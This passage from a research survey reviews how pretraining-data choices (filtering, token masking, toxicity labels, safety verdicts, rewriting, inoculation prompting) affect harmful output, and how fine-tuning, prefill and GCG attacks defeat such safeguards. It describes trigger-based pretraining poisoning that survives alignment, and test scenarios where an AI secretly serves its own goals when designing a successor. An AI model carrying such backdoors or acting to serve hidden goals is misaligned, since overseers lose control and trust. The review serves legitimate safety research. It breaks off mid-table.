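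In *Safety Pretraining*, fine-tuning on harmless data quadrupled an ordinary model's attack success rate. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, scores on hazardous biology did not change, because the models had no such knowledge to recover. They also tested an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated that protection and made the hazardous knowledge accessible again, because it was still in the model.

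The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens from scientific papers about it. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. The paper acknowledges that this is still not a large amount of training. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. Finding the right material may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though their subject matter is fairly harmless.

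Filtering did not help when the attacker supplied the information. Filtered models answered well if the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the information. This weakness matters most for models that can search the web. Still, the attacker must have access to the information, and someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help to use it.

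The filter was also imprecise. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Hazardous documents made up more than a third of that test set but are far rarer on the web, so most of what the strong filter deleted from the pretraining data was probably ordinary science. Standard benchmarks are unlikely to measure everything a model loses when that text is removed.

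The researchers also had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts and mixed these versions into the midtraining data, hoping to make the subject harder to learn later. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting whole documents throws away harmless text and misses hazardous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. A model can learn a surprising amount from such passages, just as GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and propose filtering individual tokens instead.

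They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show truly dangerous abilities. The aim was to remove medicine and keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. A classifier marked each medical token in the training data, and the researchers compared three treatments:

- In document filtering, they deleted every document that a separate classifier judged to be medical.
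- In loss masking, the model still read the medical tokens but received no training in predicting them.
- In token removal, a placeholder replaced each medical token, so the model neither read it nor learned to predict it.

Token removal was by far the most effective method. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, while their scores on non-medical subjects hardly changed. When asked open questions about health, they made errors such as calling bone cysts a type of bacteria.

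Filtering was far less effective when it started late in pretraining or when the labels contained errors. Label errors will be harder to avoid for subjects less clearly defined than medicine.

Rathi and Radford then asked whether a model without medical knowledge can still be trained to refuse medical questions. A developer would want this because a refusal is better than a confident wrong answer. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer general requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both.

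The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general requests notably more often. The loss-masking model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtering model generalised poorly, refusing general requests almost as often as medical ones. This was partly due to the form of the refusal, because when the researchers trained the models to produce a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtering model performed only slightly worse.

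Rathi and Radford argue that these results are compatible with the finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity, because the two tasks are different. To refuse medical questions, a model that has never learned medicine only has to detect that the text is unfamiliar, without understanding what the question is about. In support, they found that simple probes separated medical from other text nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models.

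The same idea may explain why the treatments differed, although the experiment didn't test this. With token removal, medical terms are almost entirely new to the model, so they stand out. With loss masking, the model has read them many times as context. Document filtering leaves them in pages that are mainly about other subjects, where the model learns to predict them like any other word. After either of these last two treatments, a medical question would be only somewhat unusual to the model, and it would be harder for the model to learn which questions to refuse.

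A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar cannot distinguish a dangerous question about infectious disease from a worried parent's question about a fever. A developer might accept that for a narrow subject such as enhancing pathogens, which few people need to discuss, but not for medicine as a whole. Both papers therefore suggest giving trusted users access to more knowledge, either by supplying the missing information in the prompt or by offering them a fully capable version of the model.

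### Why ignorance protects against some harms and not others

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference depends on whether filtering targets knowledge or a propensity. They expect filtering to protect against the misuse of knowledge, meaning precise facts that a model can learn only from a small number of documents. They do not expect it to suppress propensities, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way, such as being abusive or trying to comply with any request, and which do not depend on precise facts. They present this as a hypothesis, and they tested the claim about propensities only by attacking the two smaller models.

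Missing facts can be an effective barrier to misuse because errors compound across the steps of a procedure. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, it will give a fully correct procedure about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If filtering reduces its accuracy to 50% per step, that drops to about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). The model may still answer, but its answer will almost always be useless.

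The ToxiGen statements show that a hateful sentence can consist entirely of words that every model needs for other purposes. A filter can delete documents that combine those words abusively, but it cannot delete the words, the grammar or the facts about which groups exist. Even the strictest toxicity filter in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* only halved toxic generation. Abuse also requires no sequence of correct steps, and even a clumsy attempt does harm, whereas a failed attempt at a laboratory protocol may do none.

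Filtering pretraining data is a real obstacle to an attacker who wants a hazardous procedure, but only a minor inconvenience to one who wants abusive text. A user can get abusive text from a model that has rarely seen any by describing the style or pasting in a few examples, which anyone can write. To get a hazardous procedure from a model that doesn't know it, the user must first find the procedure or assemble a large collection of specialist text.

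Removing technical facts from the training data does not fully prevent misuse, because a capable model may work out what the filter removed. In an experiment with an invented medical world, models trained only on safe data still gave unsafe answers. Larger models are likely to be better at this kind of inference. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

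Many harmful requests also fall between the two categories. A fraudulent email requires little beyond fluent, persuasive writing, while working malware requires technical skill. A harassment campaign may combine abuse with facts about the victim. *Safety Pretraining* tests its models on harmful requests that include both programming tasks and tasks that need only prose, so each attack success rate averages over harms that filtering might prevent and harms it cannot. If the distinction between knowledge and propensities is right, safe-only pretraining should do relatively better on the technical requests than on the others when the two groups are scored separately.

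## Can a model learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it?

Evidence from small models suggests that a model can largely learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it. When researchers let a model read toxic sentences without training it to predict them, it recognised toxicity better than a model trained on the same sentences in the ordinary way, and it wrote less toxic text. Developers can also label toxic text, insert safety verdicts, rewrite the abusive parts, or prompt the model for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning. These methods reduce harmful output, but few of the experiments tested whether the model recognises toxic text, and most of the methods copy a classifier's mistakes into the model.

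### Training on the context but not the insult

An insult in the training data affects a model in two ways. The model learns to predict the insult, and it learns to use the insult as a clue to what comes next. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to keep the second effect without the first. Their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), labels every token as high-risk or low-risk and minimises

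loss = −Σ [ hᵢ × f(xᵢ) + (1 − hᵢ) × log p(xᵢ) ]

The sum is over the tokens in a document. hᵢ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for a low-risk one, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Low-risk tokens contribute to the loss as they do in ordinary pretraining. For high-risk tokens, the masked version of SLUNG sets f to 0, so they add nothing to the loss. The unlikelihood version sets f to log(1 − p(xᵢ)), so the loss grows as the model gives the token more probability.

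Take the sentence "The troll called her an idiot, so the moderators banned him", with only "idiot" labelled high-risk. With invented probabilities, four of its tokens would contribute these losses:

| Token | Probability | Ordinary training | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| called | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| idiot | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| moderators | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
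| banned | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training raises the probability of "idiot", unlikelihood training lowers it, and masked training does neither directly. All three train the model to predict "banned" with "idiot" in its context. If the troll had called her a genius, a ban would have been less likely, so representing "idiot" as an insult helps the model predict the rest of the sentence. With masked training, the model can therefore learn how the word affects a conversation without being directly trained to write it.

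Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered its data for toxicity. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. Of the 212 million Reddit tokens, 34 million were in sentences that a classifier rated definitely toxic and 81 million were in sentences it rated possibly toxic. The masked version ignored the loss on both groups. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones had slightly damaged the model.

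The researchers measured toxic generation by having each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured recognition by testing whether linear probes on the last layer's activations could separate toxic from harmless comments. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but was worst at recognition. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text improved recognition but made the output much more toxic. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced far less of it. They still had the best combination of recognition and low toxicity after the researchers fine-tuned every model on 150,000 instruction examples.

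Another model was trained on the harmless Reddit sentences without the toxic ones, a control that the 4chan experiment lacked, and it did not get better at recognising toxic text. The toxic sentences, rather than the informal conversation, therefore seem to have improved recognition. The control is imperfect because the harmless sentences came to 97 million tokens, less than half the Reddit text used to train the other models.

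Masking did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text. Perplexity on held-back documents from OLMo's own data was between 10.82 and 10.83 for every retrained model. The unlikelihood loss, which penalises toxic sentences, made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14 under masking. In shorter runs with 20 million to 320 million tokens of Reddit text, models trained with masking kept getting better at recognising toxic text as the amount of Reddit text grew, and their toxic output rose much less than under ordinary training.

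A second experiment shows that a model can learn about something it avoids writing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. Compared with ordinary training, masking cut the share of answers that used a name from 34.3% to 4.1%, and the share that were fully right from 28.2% to 20.8%. The masked model often wrote "she" or "he" instead, although nothing in its loss penalised the names. The drop in correct answers suggests that masking also loses some knowledge.

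Rathi and Radford used the same masked loss to keep medical knowledge out of a model, and it worked less well than removing the medical tokens. The model still reads the masked tokens and learns from them, which is a drawback when the aim is to keep out dangerous knowledge but helps when the aim is for the model to recognise abuse without learning to write it.

Wang and colleagues applied SLUNG only at the end of pretraining, so it still needs a test over a full run. They left resistance to adversarial prompts for future work. They also did no preference training, which is where toxic pretraining helped most in the 4chan experiment. A masked model should share that benefit if it came from the model recognising toxicity clearly, but not if it came from DPO having plenty of toxic output to penalise.

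### Labelling toxic text

An older approach, conditional training, teaches the model to write toxic text, but only after a label that marks it as toxic. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) placed a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence, based on a toxicity classifier's score. The model learns which sentences tend to follow each marker, and developers start it with the "good" marker when they want it to generate text. Maini and colleagues later used a related method when they inserted markers into harmful passages.

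Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training also made the model slightly more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering reduced toxicity less than conditional training did, but was among the best alternatives. A model trained with an unlikelihood loss from the start resisted adversarial prompts best, but did very badly at predicting last words. Scaling up the unlikelihood version of SLUNG could cause the same problem, since its developers applied the loss to less than 1% of the tokens in a short run.

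Labels also worked better when they were used from the start of pretraining. When the researchers added them only for the second half of the data, the model's output was more toxic than when they used labels throughout. However, labelling did not make the models safe against a determined user. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke abuse, the replies kept getting more toxic over ten rounds.

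The main comparison did not test recognition, but Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA did in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), using models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They divided the training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. In their better method, they added a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" to most samples scoring below 0.1, and a similar sentence labelling the text toxic to 90% of those scoring 0.5 or higher. About 65% of all samples received no label.

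With a non-toxic label in front of each prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by 61% on average. Without the label, it fell by only about 7%. A developer who releases such a model therefore has to rely on users to keep the label in place, and a user who wants abusive text can request it with the toxic label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Wang and colleagues give it as a reason to prefer SLUNG, which never trains the model to write the toxic sentences.

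On four recognition tasks, such as spotting offensive or lewd text, labelling improved scores by 1.3%, but replacing the toxic samples with clean ones improved them by 2.5%. This seems to contradict the evidence that filtering weakens recognition, possibly because the filter was mild. It replaced only 4.14% of samples, and a 2,000-token sample can contain several abusive comments and still score below 0.5, so the filtered data probably still contained plenty of abuse.

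In a separate comparison, deleting 2.5% of documents without replacing them lowered recognition by 8%. Prabhumoye and colleagues treat the replacement of deleted text as an important difference between the two filters. But losing so few documents is unlikely to lower recognition that much by itself, and this comparison involved only one pair of small models. The models also learned each recognition task from 32 examples in the prompt, which can give noisy scores. I expect chance explains a good part of the gap.

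### Putting verdicts inside the text

Putting a safety verdict after a passage, instead of a label before it, requires a model to judge what it has just read. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the 4chan experiment, uses this idea in a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. The method divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier judges each one "safe" or "unsafe", with a category such as violence if unsafe. It then inserts the verdict after the segment and, if the verdict is unsafe, adds the marker that ends a document. The model learns to write these verdicts as it would any other text, so when it later produces something harmful, it should label it unsafe and stop.

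To test whether clean data makes such a mechanism unnecessary, Li, Tang and colleagues invented a medical world with 10,000 compounds and 1,500 health outcomes. Some outcomes are safe, such as lower blood pressure, and others are unsafe, such as heart failure. The training text describes which compounds, alone or in pairs, cause which outcomes. Forward questions ask what a compound does, and backward questions ask which compound produces an outcome. Only backward questions about unsafe outcomes count as harmful, because they amount to asking how to hurt someone. Forward questions about unsafe outcomes are ordinary questions about side effects.

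The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text, and taught all of them to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models in two ways. In one, they wrote the first word of the answer and let the model continue. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmless questions.

| Training text | Success when attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on benign questions |
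|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.46% |
| Harmful items rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not compared here |
| Every unsafe outcome removed | near zero | near zero | 53.89% |
| Harmful items removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.00% |

Removing the harmful items failed because the model could reconstruct them. Its training data still included the fact that drug B leads to heart failure, and it had learned from safe examples how to reason from an outcome back to a compound. It could combine the two to produce the harmful answer. Preventing this by deletion required removing the facts about side effects too.

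The test's design makes some of the fall from 73.46% to 53.89% inevitable, because the benign questions include some about side effects, which a model trained without unsafe outcomes cannot answer. If the three kinds of benign question count equally, losing all the side-effect questions would reduce a score of 73.46% to about 49%. The result shows that the model lost the knowledge the researchers deleted, and gives little sign of wider damage. That loss would still matter to a real developer, because people need to know which drugs are dangerous together.

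Li, Tang and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They varied whether verdicts appeared in pretraining, in post-training or in both, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers under attack. In the first column below, the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. The other columns use the automated GCG attack on two sets of requests.

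| Verdicts added in | Supplied opening | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the protection came from post-training, and verdicts in pretraining helped only if post-training used them too. Using verdicts in both stages gave the most protection and also improved recognition. The model trained with verdicts throughout caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model trained with them only in post-training, although it raised slightly more false alarms. General ability changed little, and the model was no more likely to refuse harmless requests, as scored by an automated judge.

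The method is much less effective if someone else controls the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the researchers mixed 30 of their own safety examples into the attacker's data and began each response with the marker that opens a verdict. A company can do both when customers fine-tune through its servers. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The method therefore offers little protection against deliberate misuse of a model with public weights.

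It is also unclear how much toxic text the method needs. The educational pages had already passed filters for quality and safety, so most verdicts must have been "safe". Training on a less carefully filtered collection would show whether more unsafe examples improve the model's judgement.

### Rewriting the abusive parts

Rewriting replaces a toxic passage with one meant to say the same thing without the abuse, so the model never reads the original. The rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* added explanations of why something was harmful. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead try to stay as close as possible to the original meaning.

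They ask one language model to rewrite a hateful text politely while a smaller model, fine-tuned on hate speech, processes the same text. At each token, the program compares the two models' predictions. If they differ sharply, it lowers the scores of the words that the hateful model favours most. If they nearly agree, it changes very little. The program produces 18 candidate rewrites at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best value of

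score = ½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity to the original

Suppose one candidate has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.70, and another has a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90. Their scores are 0.825 and 0.80, so the program keeps the first, which is less toxic but also less faithful.

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on 640 rewritten texts. For GPT2-XL, the share of ToxiGen prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting point as 42%, which is the score of the best earlier methods.) For LLaMA2-7B, it fell from 59% to 16%. When the rewrites were made by asking for a polite version without the hateful model's guidance, GPT2-XL's share fell only to 48%.

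Perplexity also rose from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B, and the variety of word pairs in its text fell by almost half. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, dropped by about 2 points.

The paper presents rewriting as a way to remove toxicity at its source, but fine-tuning on 640 texts is a very different test from pretraining on a rewritten collection. The models had already been pretrained on web text that included toxic material, and the fine-tuning may mainly have taught them a polite style. The experiments also did not measure recognition. A model pretrained only on polite rewrites would have no examples of toxic language, so the filtering results suggest that it would be worse at recognising it.

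Some rewrites keep the prejudice and remove only the rude words. One published example still says the writer feels uneasy when a Black man enters their bookshop. The toxicity scores may miss such politely worded prejudice because the same classifier helped choose the rewrites and scored the finished models.

### Supplying the bad behaviour from outside

Useful fine-tuning examples sometimes show a trait the developer doesn't want the model to learn. In October 2025, two teams proposed the same remedy, which both call inoculation prompting. The developer adds to the training examples an instruction to show that trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

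*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding an instruction to the training examples can keep a model from picking up a habit they contain. The training answers were written in Spanish and in capital letters, and ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The researchers added the instruction only to the Spanish half, and the model later answered in French.

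Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives a rude word a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.5 after a request to be rude. The loss on that word is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Because the loss is lower with the instruction, fine-tuning changes the model's general behaviour less. Instructions unrelated to the trait did not help.

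The most relevant test for toxic text comes from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a base model with 7 billion parameters on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen because they were persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried during training, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less abusive than the comparison method, which only asked for good behaviour after training. The fifth, to write something that would "trigger a moderation API", did not work. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, though another language model judged this and may have scored politer arguments higher.

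Developers can partly predict which instructions will help. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that provoked more toxicity before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69 in the Reddit experiment. But small changes in wording can matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

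Inoculation closely resembles the toxicity labels that Prabhumoye and colleagues used in 2023, one of which was an instruction to complete the text "in a toxic manner". If Tan's explanation is right, those labels should have made the model less toxic even when the prompt had no label, yet most of the benefit disappeared without one. The difference may be that a new model doesn't know what "toxic" means. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction based on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model the fact. A model may therefore need to know toxicity reasonably well before a label can protect it, which would favour adding labels later in pretraining, though nobody has tested this.

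Tan and colleagues also found that some instructions at the time of use could still bring out bad behaviour in inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same in GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code with inoculation, even when the instructions looked harmless and had not appeared in training. A developer who tests only with the standard prompt would miss this behaviour.

In preventative steering, the developer supplies the trait through the model's activations instead of through words, adding the trait's direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless text had an average toxicity reading of 0.8 and toxic text 5.8. If fitting some rude examples requires a reading of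 5.8 and the developer adds 5 units of the toxicity direction, the weights don't have to supply any, and the reading returns to 0.8 when the developer removes those units. If the developer adds only 3 units, the weights must supply the other 2, and the reading afterwards is 2.8.

Such exact accounting is harder in real models. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on flattery and on making things up, using three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples produced the unwanted trait in 89% to 100% of cases. With the strongest preventative steering, the rate still ranged from 28% to 95%.

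Scores on MMLU and the coherence of the output hardly changed, but refusals did. Steering against made-up facts cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4% in one model, a much larger change than in the model's tendency to make up facts. Steering against flattery raised the rate from 8.2% to 11.9% in another model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller change may be noise. The larger one probably reverses damage that the fine-tuning examples had done to the model's refusals. Tang and colleagues did not test toxicity, and no one has published a trial of the method in pretraining.

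### What the methods need, and what a wrong label does

A developer who uses labels or verdicts has to run a classifier over the entire training collection, as filtering also requires. Korbak and colleagues argue that this takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the classifier can be much smaller than the model. Safety Reflection Pretraining also adds a few tokens per hundred words and needs matching post-training data. Rewriting takes far more compute per passage, since a language model writes 18 versions of each one, but only the toxic passages need to be rewritten.

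Every classifier makes mistakes, and the methods turn them into different faults:

| Method | Harmless text flagged as toxic | Toxic text the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Masked loss | The model reads it but gets no practice writing it | The model learns to write it |
| Unlikelihood loss | The model learns to avoid writing it | The model learns to write it |
| Good and bad labels | The model avoids it when given the good label | The model learns to write it under the good label |
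| Safety verdicts | The model learns to stop after it | The model learns to call it safe |
| Rewriting | The original wording is lost | The abuse stays in the data |

Many classifiers have often flagged African-American English as toxic. With such a classifier, a masked model would still learn to understand the dialect, while an unlikelihood model would learn to suppress it. Masking is therefore the least damaging method when the classifier is too strict. None of the main results break these effects down by dialect or social group.

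As with Perspective API's scores, the classifier's flags are less reliable when harmful text is rare. The classifier that Li, Tang and colleagues used caught 91.3% of unsafe responses in their tests and passed 96.4% of safe ones. If 1% of the segments in a collection were unsafe, then out of 10,000 segments the classifier would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 356, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The real share of wrong flags is probably lower, because the tests included harmless text designed to look dangerous, and educational pages are mostly easier to judge.

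With inoculation, a developer can add one instruction to the whole dataset instead of labelling each sentence. But the developer must know which trait to name, and the instruction will be wrong for every example that lacks that trait. When Wichers and colleagues added inoculation instructions to clean data, performance on the intended tasks did not fall significantly, but the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

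## When does bad text leave harm that later alignment does not remove?

Bad text is most likely to do lasting harm when a model is trained on it near the end of pretraining, or when post-training doesn't address the behaviour the model learned from it. The clearest examples involve planted documents and stories about misbehaving AI systems. The evidence on ordinary insults and slurs is indirect, because Li and colleagues measured toxicity straight after alignment and did not test whether their good result would survive further training.

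### Stories about misbehaving AI

A model that reads many accounts of AI systems deceiving people might come to expect AI assistants to do this, and then do it itself when a prompt tells it to be an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. To test for it, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between a system that serves its developers' goals and one that secretly serves the model's.

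For each of 2,671 questions, other AI models wrote thousands of matching documents, such as news reports, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes either the good action or the bad one. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

The researchers also used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from the pretraining data, then trained a model on the rest. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the data, and they repeated other text to keep the total the same.

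The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The results after post-training come from tests with a system prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model: matched questions | Base model: other questions | After post-training: matched | After post-training: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
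| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Bad examples after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good examples after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Each question has two options, so a model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time. The ordinary base model chose it 44.7% of the time, so it had almost no preference. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position, which pulls its score toward 50% because the researchers asked every question in both orders. Guessing can't explain the rates of 67% and 74%, so those two models had learned to prefer the bad action.

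Removing discussion of AI helped, and part of the benefit survived post-training: the filtered model's advantage on matched questions was 14 points before it and 6 points after. In this case, leaving ordinary web text unfiltered did lasting harm. But the blocklist removed neutral and hopeful writing about AI as well as the gloomy kind, and the filtered base model scored higher than the ordinary one on a personality test for traits such as narcissism. The researchers suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and that its answers were closer to random.

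Adding good documents worked far better than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it, so they also teach the model about misbehaviour. Adding them lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average.

### Bad text near the end of training

After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary model, but the models trained on them only at the end of pretraining behaved worse. Post-training still removed most of the damage from late exposure. On matched questions, the late-exposed models were 23 and 29 points worse than the ordinary model before post-training and about 9 points worse after it. With a prompt that identified the model only as an AI assistant, the gap after post-training was about 6 points.

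The amount of bad text cannot explain the difference. Both models trained on the same 500 million tokens of bad examples in midtraining, but the model with bad examples throughout had already trained on 5 billion tokens of them. It was exposed to eleven times as much bad text as the midtraining-only model, yet it chose the bad action half as often after post-training. Early exposure seems to have protected the model against late exposure.

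That finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily, because it comes from single training runs and the drop in bad choices described earlier is unexplained. The evidence that late exposure causes harm is stronger, because the harm appeared in two separately trained models and on questions with no matching documents.

The concentration of bad examples made little difference in the end. They made up about 1% of the text in midtraining for one model, and half of the text in an extra stage after midtraining for the other. The higher concentration did more harm to the base model, but after post-training the two models were within half a point of each other.

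Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the effect of order more directly. They made several copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Every copy then received the same supervised fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests and the same DPO on UltraFeedback, the general preference data that Li and colleagues also used.

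After fine-tuning, the model copy trained last on web pages and the one trained last on safety text refused at nearly the same rate. DPO then made both copies refuse less often, because the preference data rewarded helpful answers and did little to reward refusing. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-page copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy.

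To test the effect of order alone, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last. When it came first, they fell by 35.9 points, leaving almost no protection.

This experiment measured how the effect of helpful text wears off, and it doesn't show that the effect of harmful text would wear off the same way. It does make the late harm in *Alignment Pretraining* easier to believe, since in both cases the last text before post-training had an outsized influence. It also shows that ordinary testing can miss such effects. A developer who compared the copies after fine-tuning would have found them equally safe, because the difference showed up only after the next stage of training.

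The refusal rates also overstate the protection. The copy trained last on safety text refused more harmless requests too, and a classifier's harmfulness scores for the answers differed at most weakly between the copies.

If the last text in pretraining has the most effect, the good result with 4chan may depend on when the model is trained on the posts. Li and colleagues mixed them in throughout pretraining. In the masking experiment described earlier, the toxic Reddit text came in the last 4 billion tokens, and ordinary training on it made the output much more toxic. Nobody has compared early and late exposure to the same toxic text. Until someone does, developers have good reason to check the final stages of pretraining most carefully, and these stages are also the easiest to check because they use far less text.

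### How much bad text is enough?

Lu and colleagues found that the effect of the final safety text depended on its share of all the training text. Five hundred million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when they followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining. The same text preserved 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens, which is within the variation between runs, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. With 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 50 million tokens of safety text still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none.

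In this setting, text could have an effect when it made up 0.1% to 1% of the total, but not at 0.01%. The late bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* made up about 0.09% of the model's pretraining and midtraining text, near the bottom of the effective range.

Deliberate attacks can work with much less. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. In one attack, the documents showed an assistant replying with gibberish whenever a message contained a trigger, a particular string of characters. The attack survived fine-tuning and DPO even when the planted text made up only 0.001% of the data, or roughly a million of the approximately 100 billion tokens each model was trained on. *Alignment Pretraining* cites later work which found that poisoning takes a nearly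 constant number of samples, whatever the size of the dataset.

An attack needs so little text because its trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns what follows it from the planted documents alone. For ordinary insults, the training data also includes millions of forum threads in which people disagreed politely, and the model learns how often each outcome occurs. The share of toxic text should therefore matter more for everyday abuse than for a planted trigger.

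Small amounts of bad text can also matter in fine-tuning, where the whole dataset is small. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless examples plus fewer than 100 unsafe ones. These models behaved unsafely more often than models fine-tuned on the harmless examples alone.

Image generators show what exposure does when no later training uses the model's knowledge to suppress bad output. Friedrich and colleagues measured these rates of unsafe images:

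| Share of unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
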